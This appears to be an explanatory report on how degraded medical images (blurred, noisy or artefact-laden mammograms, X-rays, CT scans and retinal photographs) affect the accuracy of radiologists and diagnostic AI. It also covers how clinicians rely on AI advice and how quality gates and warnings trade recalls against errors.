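Some of the ordinary X-rays in these experiments were difficult to read and could be seen as a substitute for poor-quality ones. Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment included two cases with abnormalities in commonly missed places, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Accuracy on these cases depended heavily on whether the advice was right. This fits the pattern in the photograph experiments, where people were worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes when they could not easily check its advice.

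However, a difficult image may still contain everything the reader needs. In another case from the same experiment, overlapping ribs could look like a nodule, but the researchers say that participants could have reached the correct diagnoses by magnifying the X-ray and adjusting its contrast. Training or more time might have helped someone who accepted wrong advice on that film to find the mistake. Magnifying a film does not recover detail lost to movement blur.

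Two equally difficult films could also lead a radiologist to rely on the AI to different degrees, depending on why they are difficult. She may expect software trained on thousands of films to find a small abnormality behind the heart more easily than she can, but she has less reason to expect that when the film is blurred.

Researchers could test this by extending Gaube and colleagues' design. They could prepare a clear and a blurred version of each chest X-ray, assign the versions at random, and attach the same correct or wrong advice to both. Some participants would need to read each version without advice, to show how much the blur reduced their own accuracy. Each participant who received advice would also need to see many more than two wrong suggestions. If a doctor saw only one on a clear film and one on a blurred film, chance could easily decide which mistake she caught.

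## How much poor images harm clinicians and AI separately

When a doctor and the AI disagree about a blurred film, she should usually side with whichever is more accurate on such films. Which one is more accurate depends on how accurate each is on clear films and how much accuracy each loses when films are blurred. An AI that is much more accurate than the doctor on clear films could lose more accuracy than she does and still be the better reader of blurred ones.

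Most of the direct measurements come from mammography.

### The worst image radiologists feel they can read

Boita, van Engen and colleagues (2021), in *How does image quality affect radiologists’ perceived ability for image interpretation*, asked 15 breast radiologists from five countries how poor a mammogram could become before they no longer felt able to interpret it. The researchers took one view from each of 45 cases, including 30 cancers, and simulated five defects separately at six levels of severity. The defects were lower resolution, which blurs fine detail; quantum noise, the grain that appears when fewer X-rays reach the detector; correlated noise, a change in texture that image processing can introduce; too much contrast; and too little contrast.

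Each radiologist saw the original, numbered 1, and then the six worse versions in order, numbered 2 to 7. The researchers pointed out any lesion beforehand. The radiologist then chose the worst version that she still found acceptable for interpreting the lesion and searching the rest of the breast. The table gives the median choices.

| Defect | Calcifications | Soft tissue lesions and normal breasts |
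|---|---|---|
| Lower resolution | 3.5 | 5 |
| Quantum noise | 3 | 4 |
| Correlated noise | 3 | 3 |
| Lower contrast | 2 | 2 |
| Higher contrast | 1.5 | 2 |

Radiologists were less willing to accept blur and quantum noise when interpreting calcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer. Both differences were statistically significant. Quantum noise levels 3 and 4 imitated radiation doses 30% and 45% below normal. Relative noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, so these images had about 20% and 35% more noise for the same signal.

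The rows cannot be compared with one another, because a step in contrast may have been more severe than a step in resolution. The low tolerance for extra contrast may also be specific to these images, which all came from one manufacturer's machines and already had high contrast.

These results describe how able radiologists felt, which was probably influenced by knowing where the lesion was. A faint cluster of calcifications is easier to see when someone has pointed to it. Boita and colleagues note that their radiologists were more comfortable with low doses than would be expected from an earlier study by Warren and colleagues, in which readers had to detect calcifications without knowing where they were. A radiologist who feels comfortable with a grainy mammogram may still miss something in it.

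### Radiologists and AI on the same degraded mammograms

Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center presented a test that measured accuracy at the 2025 European Congress of Radiology. Her three co-authors all worked on the earlier study. The abstract appears in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session*, but several searches found no full paper.

The team simulated the same five defects on 80 mammograms, of which 40 showed cancer, 20 showed benign findings and 20 were normal. They simulated each defect at two levels, one just mild enough for radiologists to accept and one realistic but too severe to accept. Thirteen expert breast radiologists from five countries and two commercial AI systems, which the abstract does not name, rated the probability of cancer on every mammogram.

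The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer higher than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (2025) lists the results at each level.

| Reader | Standard quality | Lowest acceptable quality | Unacceptable quality |
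|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, on average | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AI system A | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| AI system B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Both AI systems got worse while the radiologists stayed level, but the sample was small and only system B's fall on the unacceptable images was statistically significant (p = 0.02). System A's fall was larger but less certain (p = 0.06), and its AUC of 0.61 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.74. The abstract compares each reader's AUC with that reader's own result on standard images. It reports no test of whether the AI systems' AUCs fell more than the radiologists' did, so the evidence for a larger fall is suggestive.

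Although system B did worse on the unacceptable mammograms, it still ranked them better than the radiologists ranked the standard ones. If errors are independent and each reader is equally accurate with and without cancer, the calculation used for the chest films gives a rough estimate of how often a radiologist would be right when she disagrees with each system. With system B, she would be right about 24% of the time on standard images and 38% on unacceptable ones. With system A, the figures would be 54% and 62%. She should therefore give either system less weight when the image is poor, but still usually defer to system B. To know which kind of system she has, she would need its accuracy on both good and poor images.

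Radiologists would have rejected the worst mammograms, but their steady AUC also shows that, on average, they separated cancers from other cases as well as before. Their confidence in reading an image can therefore fall without a loss of accuracy. Lee and Moray's comparison of trust and self-confidence predicts that a radiologist who loses confidence on such an image will rely on the AI. She would then be relying on it where its accuracy has fallen and hers may not have. But the average covers five defects and several kinds of lesion, so it could hide a real loss, such as missed calcifications on the blurred images.

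### Changed decisions

The team also recorded whether each reader would recall the woman for further tests. They set each AI system's threshold so that it cleared as many healthy women as the radiologists did on standard images.

| Reader | Same decision at lowest acceptable quality | Same decision at unacceptable quality |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 82% |
| AI system A | 75% | 68% |
| AI system B | 80% | 78% |

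Only system A's 68% differed reliably, apparently from the radiologists' rate. On 80 mammograms, it means about 26 changed decisions.

The comparison probably understates how much more the degradation affected the AI systems than the radiologists. Radiologists often change their minds when they read an identical image twice, so some of the 18% of decisions they changed would have changed without any loss of quality. Diagnostic software normally gives the same answer for the same file, so nearly all of its changes would come from the degradation. Having the radiologists read the standard images twice would have shown how many of their changes to subtract.

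### Exposure and compression in routine screening

Simulated defects don't show how the variation found in ordinary screening affects accuracy. A team led by William Lotter studied that variation in *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025), using 28,278 mammograms from 22,626 women. Of these, 324 led to a breast cancer diagnosis within a year. The researchers compared the radiologists' interpretations with those of 11 leading models from an international competition and an ensemble of those models. They looked for links between accuracy and seven features of each examination, including the X-ray exposure and how hard the machine compressed the breast.

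AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that, overall, radiologists detected 79.3% of cancers and correctly cleared 88.7% of women without cancer, while the AI ensemble scored 76.9% on both measures.

| Change in the examination | Radiologists' specificity | AI's specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure higher by one standard deviation | No detectable change | 4.5 points lower |
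| Compression force higher by one standard deviation | 1.3 points lower | No detectable change |

For every 1,000 women without cancer, the higher exposure would mean about 45 more false alarms from the AI, and the higher compression would mean about 13 more from the radiologists. Compression therefore harmed the AI's performance less than the radiologists', although the effect was small.

More exposure normally reduces grain, and firmer compression spreads the tissue out and limits movement, so the AI's extra false alarms occurred on images that a radiologist might have considered good. The settings also depend on the patient, since a thick or dense breast needs more exposure. Lotter and colleagues adjusted for several clinical factors, but because the study was observational, the women may still have differed in other ways.

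According to AuntMinnie, Lotter and colleagues suggest that measurable settings could help radiologists judge when to trust the AI more or less. That would be useful because an image's appearance can mislead them. A radiologist who trusted the AI most on the cleanest images might have trusted this ensemble most where it raised the most false alarms.

### Photographs of chest X-rays

Direct comparisons outside mammography seem scarcer. *CheXphotogenic* (2020) tested AI models on photographs of chest X-rays, which a doctor might take with a smartphone to get advice from software. Most models did significantly worse on the photographs than on the original digital files. Across models and diseases, there were 13 significant drops, but the model ended up significantly less accurate than radiologists in only six of those cases.

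The paper concludes that the models remained largely equivalent to radiologists. This result indicates how good the models' advice was after their performance dropped, but not how much a photograph would have lowered a radiologist's own accuracy. Both would matter to a doctor looking at the same photograph on her phone.

### Image-and-text models

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of models that answer questions about images. It covered 40 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and some built for medicine, and used 24,894 multiple-choice questions about seven types of medical image, with 18 kinds of simulated degradation.

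Three radiologists set the severity of each kind of degradation. The milder level left the diagnostic features intact, while the more severe level made diagnosis difficult but possible. The radiologists also removed questions if the degradation had destroyed the detail needed to answer them or if a reader could answer them without the image. This makes the test fairer to the models, because every remaining question should have been answerable.

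| Models | Average accuracy on degraded images | Fall from original images |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 49.2% | 3.2 points |
| Open-source, general | 31.6% | 2.9 points |
| Medical | 35.6% | 2.8 points |

Accuracy fell by an average of only 3.0 points across all 40 models, although the paper describes a "severe accuracy collapse". That average combines the mild and severe levels, and Liu and colleagues report that accuracy fell much faster between mild and severe than between original and mild. Training on medical images did not obviously protect the models, since the medical models started with lower accuracy and lost almost as many points as the commercial ones.

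Artefacts such as streaks on CT scans did the most harm. Among the commercial models, they lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 4.3 for movement, about 3 each for noise and blur, and 2.2 for changes in brightness and contrast. These figures are easier to compare with one another than radiologists' tolerance of different defects in the mammography study, because radiologists set the severity of each defect by the same standard.

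Liu and colleagues write that physicians can usually cope with such defects and still reach the right diagnosis, but the study did not have clinicians answer the questions, so the results cannot show whether these models lose more accuracy than people do. The models tested were released by the end of 2025, and later ones may cope better. Many of the models also did poorly on the original images, which is a bigger problem for clinicians.

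### How a poor image produces an AI error

Diagnostic software usually turns an image into a score in stages. The first stages of a neural network respond to small patterns such as edges and specks, and later stages combine them into larger structures. The last stage converts the result into a score such as 78%. Training adjusts how much each pattern counts by comparing the software's answers with known diagnoses.

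Blur removes the smallest patterns first. If it replaces each pixel with the average of the three-by-three block around it, a calcification one pixel wide keeps only a ninth of its contrast, while the middle of a mass 20 pixels wide keeps all of it. This fits the radiologists' greater concern about blur when they had to interpret calcifications. *MedProbCLIP* (2026), a paper on software that matches chest X-rays to written reports, also describes blur as removing fine structure essential for interpretation.

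A low dose makes an image grainier. *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that processing to remove the grain can also make detail harder to perceive. A chest film could then look smoother to the doctor but contain less evidence for her or the software to use.

The software can also fail when an image retains all the relevant detail but differs from the images it was trained on. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) describes degraded scans as data from outside the training distribution. It adds that faults that arise during scanning are fundamentally different from the noise and blur that researchers add to everyday photographs. Software that handles blurred photographs well may therefore still fail on a scan of a patient who moved.

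Unfamiliar images can shift all the software's scores. If extra grain makes every breast look slightly more like one with calcifications, the software detects more cancers but also raises more false alarms, as a reader does when she lowers her response criterion. Its AUC stays the same because the order of the scores does not change.

A hospital could correct such a shift by raising the threshold for grainy images, but this would not correct lost detail, which makes the healthy and diseased scores overlap more. The falling AUCs in Verboom's test suggest a worse problem than a uniform shift in her two systems' scores. The loss of specificity at higher exposure could come from a shift, a loss of information or both. If it was only a shift, the AI should also have detected more cancers.

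Artefacts can also look like disease. The radiologists in the 2021 mammography study disliked correlated noise because it created specks that resembled calcifications, and software could mistake the specks for calcifications too. Artefacts can make software miss disease as well. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model found a liver lesion on a clean CT scan but missed it after the researchers added artefacts caused by taking too few X-ray views, even though the lesion was still visible.

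The haze at the lung base in the emergency doctor's image could lead the software to mistake the blurred edge of the diaphragm for pneumonia and raise its score, or to miss real pneumonia because movement has blurred its texture.

### The AI's confidence on poor images

A score of 78% reflects how closely patterns in the image resemble those of disease in the training data. It doesn't necessarily measure whether the image is good enough to judge. If an artefact resembles pneumonia, the score can rise as the image gets worse.

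Liu and colleagues looked at confidence by asking each model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its answers. A model that kept giving the same answer counted as confident. They calculated confidence as

C = 1 − H / log K

where K is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the ten answers were spread. With four options, ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, and an even split between two options gives 0.5. The researchers then subtracted the model's accuracy from its average confidence and called a positive result overconfidence.

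The models were reportedly overconfident, and the gap between their confidence and their accuracy widened as the images got worse. Their answers stayed consistent even as more of them were wrong, so a doctor who checked an answer by asking the same question again could be falsely reassured.

By this measure, though, a model that guessed evenly among four options would count as underconfident, because its confidence would be about zero and its accuracy 25%. A gap of zero therefore doesn't mean that confidence matches accuracy. The paper also says that a model shows an "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", named after the tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves, if its accuracy falls and the gap stays the same or grows, so a model would show the effect even if its confidence fell by exactly as much as its accuracy. The widening of the gap that the paper reports is better evidence of a problem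 than this label.

Consistency is also different from the confidence percentage that a clinician sees on the screen. A system could give steady answers and display low confidence, or the reverse. Rainey and colleagues tested software on X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital and found that it could display high confidence when it was wrong, but their study does not show whether poor image quality makes this more common.

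On ordinary mammograms, an AI's certainty can indicate how accurate its readings are. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes another study by Verboom and colleagues, which used more than 40,000 past screening examinations. A strategy that used the AI's confidence would have cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection rates. According to AJMC, a healthcare news outlet, the AI had a higher AUC on examinations where it was certain than on those where it was uncertain.

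That result supports using certainty to sort ordinary screening images. It does not show that certainty would fall when noise or blur makes the AI less accurate, because a measure can separate easy cases from hard ones on good images and still miss a general decline in accuracy on poor ones. Verboom told AuntMinnieEurope that her team wants AI systems to flag images whose quality they cannot handle. Her 80 degraded mammograms would allow a first test of whether certainty can identify such images. If it can, the AI should become less certain on the mammograms where degradation turned a correct recall decision into a wrong one.

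### Whether people and AI fail on the same images

The more a radiologist and an AI make the same mistakes on poor images, the less the AI's agreement should reassure the radiologist. The studies of degraded medical images described here do not measure how much their mistakes overlap.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the overlap is incomplete. *CheXphotogenic* cites experiments from 2018 in which people and neural networks made different patterns of errors on noisy and distorted everyday images. In the same experiments, training a network on one kind of distortion did not prepare it for others. The networks were older and the images were not medical, so diagnostic software may behave differently.

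Lotter's mammography results suggest the same, since the AI raised more false alarms at higher exposure and the radiologists raised more at higher compression. But both could still have had trouble with the same difficult breasts within each group of examinations.

Verboom and colleagues could use their existing readings to measure directly how often radiologists and system A changed their recall decisions on the same mammograms. At unacceptable quality, radiologists changed 18% of their decisions and system A changed 32%. If the changes were unrelated, both would change on about 6% of mammograms. A much higher figure, up to the maximum of 18%, would suggest that poor quality tends to affect both on the same images.

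Changed decisions would give only a first indication, because some changes correct an earlier mistake. A better analysis would count the mammograms that the clinician and the AI both got wrong, separately for women with and without cancer, and compare each count with the number their individual error rates would predict if their errors were independent. Doing this for each image defect could show when agreement between them should be given less weight. For instance, correlated noise might cause both to report the same false calcifications, while a change in contrast might cause errors in only one.

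## AI support in clinics where images are often poor

Clinic staff can retake a poor image, send it to a specialist, or accept it because other patients are waiting, which the experiments did not allow. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses in Thailand make these choices while using Google's software to screen people for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes.

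### Retinal screening in Thailand

The researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months, observed screenings and interviewed the nurses. Before the clinics had the software, a nurse photographed each retina, made a first assessment and sent the image to an eye specialist, usually at another site. Photographs that looked normal went by email in batches covering several weeks, and results typically took another week or two. Most nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but could not judge how severe it was.

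The software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, but its designers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject any below a quality threshold. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, mentions blurs and dark areas as typical faults.

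The share of patients affected may have been higher than the share of images. Suppose each patient has one photograph per eye, a fifth of photographs fail, and one failure is enough for a referral. Then 20% of patients would be referred to a specialist because of poor image quality if both photographs always failed together, and 36% if they failed independently.

Under the original protocol, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated the nurses, especially when they thought the image showed no disease. They sometimes lost time retaking or editing images. The researchers then changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral.

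The software did not grade these images for disease, so the nurses were disputing its assessment of image quality. Beede notes that clinicians also differ over which images are gradable, depending on their experience and equipment. A nurse might have read a rejected photograph correctly, or missed disease hidden by the blur. Researchers could measure how often each happened by comparing the nurses' readings of rejected images with later eye examinations.

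Beede and colleagues report that several nurses felt doctors dismissed their readings, and hoped the software's results would prove them right. When the software rejected an image, it also left these nurses without a result to show.

Later evidence on the system covers its accuracy better than what happens to poor images. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected more cases of vision-threatening retinopathy than the specialists who checked its work, with about the same specificity. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, lists how objectively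 the software decides which images are ungradable as one of the unanswered questions. Google has since reported that the model has supported more than 600,000 screenings, but this total does not show how many images it rejected or how staff responded.

### Doctors who could overrule the software

A screening programme in Navarre, Spain, recorded image quality and doctors' decisions. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) compared 19,828 patients screened before the hospital introduced its own software in July 2020 with 22,962 screened afterwards. Nurses took the photographs, and four trained general practitioners (GPs) decided which ones an ophthalmologist should review. The ophthalmologist then decided whether the patient needed an in-person examination. After July 2020, the GPs saw the software's proposal before they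 looked at the images.

The software proposes a referral if it detects more than mild retinopathy or classes the image as ungradable. It classed 12.2% of cases as ungradable in 2019, 20.9% in 2021 and 7% in 2023. In 2021, it proposed referring 35% of patients, about three-fifths of them because of poor image quality. The GPs did not refer more patients during that period. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the GPs lowered their quality standards and looked for disease in images they would previously have called ungradable. They suggest that the pandemic may have contributed to this, and that the GPs' flexibility spared the ophthalmologists extra work.

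However, the quality figures come from the software. If the images changed in a way that affected the software but not human readers, the GPs could have kept their old standards and just disagreed with it. In an earlier test on 489 eyes, three ophthalmologists judged 15 to be ungradable. Judging by its results, the software correctly rejected about eight of these and wrongly rejected about 13 of the other 474. A GP who overruled a rejection might therefore often have been right, although 15 eyes are too few for a firm estimate.

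There is also some evidence that the images did get worse. Ophthalmologists called in 2.58% of patients for an examination in 2019 and 9.29% in 2021, perhaps partly because they could not read the photographs either. Disease that had progressed during the pandemic could also have contributed.

The four GPs used the software's advice very differently.

| GP | Cases read with AI | Referral proposals followed | Non-referral proposals followed | Patients called for examination |
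|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 23.4% | 99.9% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 61.2% | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 86.6% | 94.6% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 428 | 29.1% | 98.5% | 6.1% |

All four GPs accepted nearly every all-clear, but they differed greatly in how often they acted on an alarm. Reporting only overall compliance would have hidden most of this difference, since GP 1 followed roughly 80% of all proposals and GP 3 roughly 92%. The GPs read random cases from the same population, so differences between their patients are unlikely to explain it, unless some GPs read more of their cases in the years when images were poor.

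These figures combine alarms about disease with alarms about image quality. GP 1 may have distrusted the software's ability to detect retinopathy, or may have been more willing to read a poor photograph. In a blind review of 328 referral proposals that GPs had rejected in 2020 and 2021, an ophthalmologist judged that 93% of the patients needed a referral. That suggests considerable under-reliance. But the researchers chose cases in which the GP had recorded mild retinopathy, so the result may not apply to cases that the software flagged only for image quality.

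Agreement between the GPs and the software, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.2 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023. Better images could explain part of this, because fewer rejections leave fewer chances to disagree. GP 1's record is stronger evidence that the software changed behaviour. GP 1's agreement rose from 0.05 in 2019 to between 0.20 and 0.32 after the software arrived, even though the images were worst in the first two years. Without a control group, as Pinto and colleagues acknowledge, other changes in the programme could be responsible.

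### False alarms on brain scans

In Navarre, many alarms explicitly marked images that the software could not read. Software can also flag a fault in the image as disease. Radiologists complained of this in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read head CT scans remotely with software that marks possible bleeding.

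Only 18% of respondents thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 34% agreed that the time spent checking them outweighed the software's benefits. Twenty-two free-text comments mentioned false alarms, which radiologists commonly blamed on calcium deposits, artefacts near the skull, movement or streaks. The researchers did not check these explanations against the scans or count how often each cause occurred. Calcium deposits can look bright, like fresh blood, even on a good scan. The survey therefore cannot show what share of the false alarms came from poor images.

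It also did not cover whether radiologists trusted the software less when a patient had moved. Few trusted the software when it disagreed with them, but 31% said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions, and 32% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it.

A hypothetical example shows why the cause of the false alarms matters. Of 1,000 scans, 5% show bleeding and 100 were taken while the patient moved. The software detects 90% of bleeds whether or not the patient moved, but it wrongly flags 5% of scans without bleeding when the patient kept still and 25% when the patient moved.

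| Scans | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 without movement | about 41 | about 43 | 49% |
| 100 with movement | about 5 | about 24 | 16% |

The scans with movement make up a tenth of the total but produce more than a third of the false alarms. A radiologist who noticed this could give less weight to alarms on those scans, but one who noticed only that most alarms were false might also dismiss alarms on clear scans, where half are correct.

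### Software that judges the scan itself

Radiologists would see fewer poor scans if someone caught the fault while the patient was still in the scanner room. In the preprint *Decision Support That Respects Human Judgment*, which has not been peer reviewed, Rao (2026) tested software intended to help with this at a single CT site. The software checked the scan's technical quality, such as whether it contained artefacts, and did not assess disease.

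CT technologists, who operate the scanners, did their quality checks with and without the software. The software showed a recommendation with a broad band of confidence and a brief reason, and they could accept or override it with one click. They worked faster and made fewer errors with the software. Their overrides varied with the confidence level shown, which Rao interprets as calibrated trust. The abstract doesn't give the number of technologists or the override rates.

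Calibrated trust would require more than overriding low-confidence recommendations more often. Suppose technologists overrode 5% of the high-confidence recommendations and 40% of the low-confidence ones, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. They would then be showing no ability to tell which recommendations were wrong. Their overrides would still be useful if the software's low-confidence recommendations were wrong much more often than its high-confidence ones, but harmful if its confidence was misleading.

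The study compared the AI support with no AI, so it also cannot separate the benefit of showing confidence and reasons from the benefit of the recommendations themselves. Still, the technologists' decisions affect which poor scans reach a radiologist. A blurred scan may go forward for diagnosis if a technologist wrongly overrides a warning, and the patient may have a second scan and another dose of radiation if she wrongly accepts one.

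### Retakes, workarounds and repeated errors

Some clinics plan to retake poor photographs. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes a primary care service that screened 1,052 patients over 18 months with the AI software IDx-DR. When the software could not grade a photograph, staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and took another. A wider pupil lets in more light, so the second photograph can show detail the first missed.

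Repeating a photograph under the same conditions is less promising. If a quality gate wrongly accepts one unreadable photograph in ten, a nurse who takes three unreadable photographs has a 27% chance that at least one will be accepted, assuming the attempts are independent. Brightening a dark photograph can cause a similar problem, because it might pass the gate without regaining any detail. A doctor who later sees only the accepted version would not know how many attempts the gate had rejected, and might trust the software's reading too much.

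Time pressure affects whether staff retake a poor image, because each retake makes other patients in the queue wait longer. In some of the Thai clinics, the software was slow because it had to upload each image over a poor internet connection. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

Clinicians in practice also see the same software's mistakes over many months, whereas participants in Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment saw too few X-rays to learn which kinds of image the software t
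ends to get wrong. Radiologists who use haemorrhage software every day complain about movement and streaks, which suggests that some think they have learned this. But they may remember the most annoying false alarms better than the most common ones, and they may never find out about bleeds that both they and the software missed.

### Why clinic records cannot isolate image quality

Patients with poor images often differ from those with good ones. Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Powered Fundus Cameras Diagnose Diabetic Retinopathy* lists severe cataracts and other eye disease among the reasons software rates an exam's quality as insufficient. In the emergency department, breathless patients are more likely to move during an X-ray, and also more likely to have pneumonia, than patients who can hold their breath.

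If patients who move during imaging are sicker than those who keep still, blur can appear to change how doctors use AI. Suppose the software is right 85% of the time for patients with and without pneumonia, whether or not the image is blurred. If 20% of the patients who kept still have pneumonia, 59% of the software's alarms on their images are correct. If 50% of those who moved have it, 85% of the alarms are correct. An emergency doctor could therefore sensibly act on a larger share of the alarms from blurred images, even if blur had no effect on her trust in the software or in her own judgment.

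Clinics also differ in staff and equipment. MDedge reports a comparison where 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics used a trained photographer. The share of patients with more than mild retinopathy also differed significantly between the settings. If doctors at the two kinds of clinic relied on AI to different degrees, it would be hard to tell whether the images, the patients or the staff were responsible.

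Planned retakes could help separate these influences. When staff dilate a patient's pupils and repeat a photograph, they get a poor image and a better one of the same eye, from the same clinic on the same day. Researchers could randomly assign some doctors to read the first image and others to read the second, both with AI advice. The Navarre software would suit such a study because it gives a disease score even for images it labels ungradable.

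### Who bears the harm

The people whose photographs are most likely to be poor can also have the most difficulty reaching a specialist. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* notes that 80% of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries, where field workers with little training often do the screening in medical camps or public spaces. They use handheld cameras and do not routinely dilate the pupils, which together reportedly lowers the share of gradable images by about 20%. Equipment also varies within countries. According to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, the cameras in Thailand's national programme ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels.

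*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that half of Thailand's ophthalmologists practise in Bangkok. Most patients with diabetes live in areas at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists typically work, so a rejected photograph can mean a long journey. According to Beede, an unnecessary referral leads to travel, missed work and anxiety about a possible false positive.

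In Navarre, the same decision burdens patients less. If the software had made the first decision alone since 2020, it would have referred 27% of patients, compared with the 15% the GPs referred. Most of the burden would have fallen on the ophthalmologists, who look at the photographs remotely before calling anyone in. In the Thai clinics, patients bore the burden until the researchers changed the protocol.

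Patients who cannot travel to a specialist face a more serious harm. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, the software rejects the photographs of 200, and 20 of those patients have retinopathy that needs treatment. If half of the 200 never reach a specialist, about ten people will go without treatment, even though the software misdiagnosed no one. At a clinic with better cameras, the same software might reject the photographs of only 50 people, who may also live closer to a hospital.

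Lowering the quality threshold would spare some patients the journey, but more patients would receive advice based on images the software reads less accurately. The sources describe the distances, the equipment and the rejected images but do not compare missed disease between groups. Pinto and colleagues did not test their software separately by age, sex, existing illness or clinic, so their results cannot show whether, for example, patients with cataracts benefited less than others.

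## Safeguards and rules for using AI on poor images

A hospital can try to stop poor images from reaching the AI. If that fails, the hospital can change what the AI shows clinicians or how clinicians use the AI. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards with clinicians reading poor images, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks or tests of the software alone.

### Quality gates and retakes

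A quality gate scores each image and blocks or flags those below a threshold. If the patient is still there, staff can repeat the image. The emergency doctor's patient would then receive another small dose of radiation and have to try again to hold his breath.

A repeat scan is more likely to succeed if staff know what went wrong. *Automating quality control in cardiac magnetic resonance* describes AI that grades heart scans separately for bad positioning and for movement. If the scan is badly positioned, staff need to repeat the quick scans they use to line it up. If the patient moved, staff might explain the breathing instructions again or switch to a faster type of imaging. The AI accurately predicted whether trained physicians would want a repeat. The scans came from 92 radiographers at a single centre, and the study did not measure whether patients got better diagnoses.

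*Prostate MRI quality improvement*, a roadmap from a specialist working group, notes that vendors have begun adding quality scores to commercial AI, but nobody has yet validated their effect in clinics. It also argues that diagnostic AI often needs good images more than experienced readers do. A quality gate that copies experts' standards could therefore accept images that only a person can read. It could also reject images that the AI can still read well, as the stronger system in Verboom's mammography test could. A hospital needs to know how its own software's accuracy changes with the quality score before it chooses a threshold.

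Suppose 1,000 patients have one image each, and 200 of the images are poor. The software is wrong on 30% of the poor images and 5% of the usable ones, which makes 100 errors. Staff repeat every rejected image once. Half of the repeats pass the gate, and the software is wrong on 5% of those. Patients whose repeats fail have to return on another day.

| Gate | Poor images rejected | Usable images rejected | Patients recalled | AI errors avoided | AI errors remaining |
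|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Lenient | 100 | 20 | 60 | 28 | 72 |
| Medium | 160 | 80 | 120 | 46 | 54 |
| Strict | 190 | 240 | 215 | 58 | 42 |

The lenient gate avoids one error for about every two patients recalled. Moving from lenient to medium requires about three more recalls for each further error avoided, and moving from medium to strict requires about eight. The medium gate already rejects most of the poor images, so most of the extra images the strict gate rejects are usable.

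Recalls can also cause missed disease, because some patients never return. Suppose that 10% of the patients have the disease, the software is equally accurate for sick and healthy patients, and a fifth of recalled patients never return. About 10 people would then have undetected disease with no gate, 8.4 with the lenient gate, 7.8 with the medium one and 8.5 with the strict one. These figures include both the AI's misses and the sick patients who never return. The strict gate would still prevent more false alarms than the medium one, and if every recalled patient returned, it would also leave the fewest people with undetected disease.

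The table includes AI errors that a clinician would have caught. If clinicians would have caught half of the errors, the medium gate would prevent 23 wrong diagnoses instead of 46 and still require 120 recalls. A clinic can reduce the recalls by sending rejected images to a specialist, as the Thai clinics eventually did.

### Warnings that leave the advice visible

A clinic could instead show the advice with a warning that the image is poor. Patients would not have to return, and clinicians would keep advice that may be right. But clinicians can often see the blur themselves, and a general warning does not tell them whether the software has become less accurate than they are. A warning such as "On images this blurred, the software is right 65% of the time" would be more useful, if the manufacturer or hospital had measured the software's accuracy on such images.

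A vague warning could also make clinicians reject good advice. Rainey and colleagues point out that low trust may be a problem when the AI is more accurate than the person on a degraded image. They recommend comparing human and AI performance at different image resolutions, which would provide the figures needed for a useful warning.

Asking doctors to judge whether the AI is right may do little by itself to improve their diagnoses. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024), 20 doctors read the written histories of 20 patients. Each history came with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and half of the lists contained the right one. Ten of the doctors also had to judge whether each list contained the right diagnosis. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others,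 but the difference was not statistically significant.

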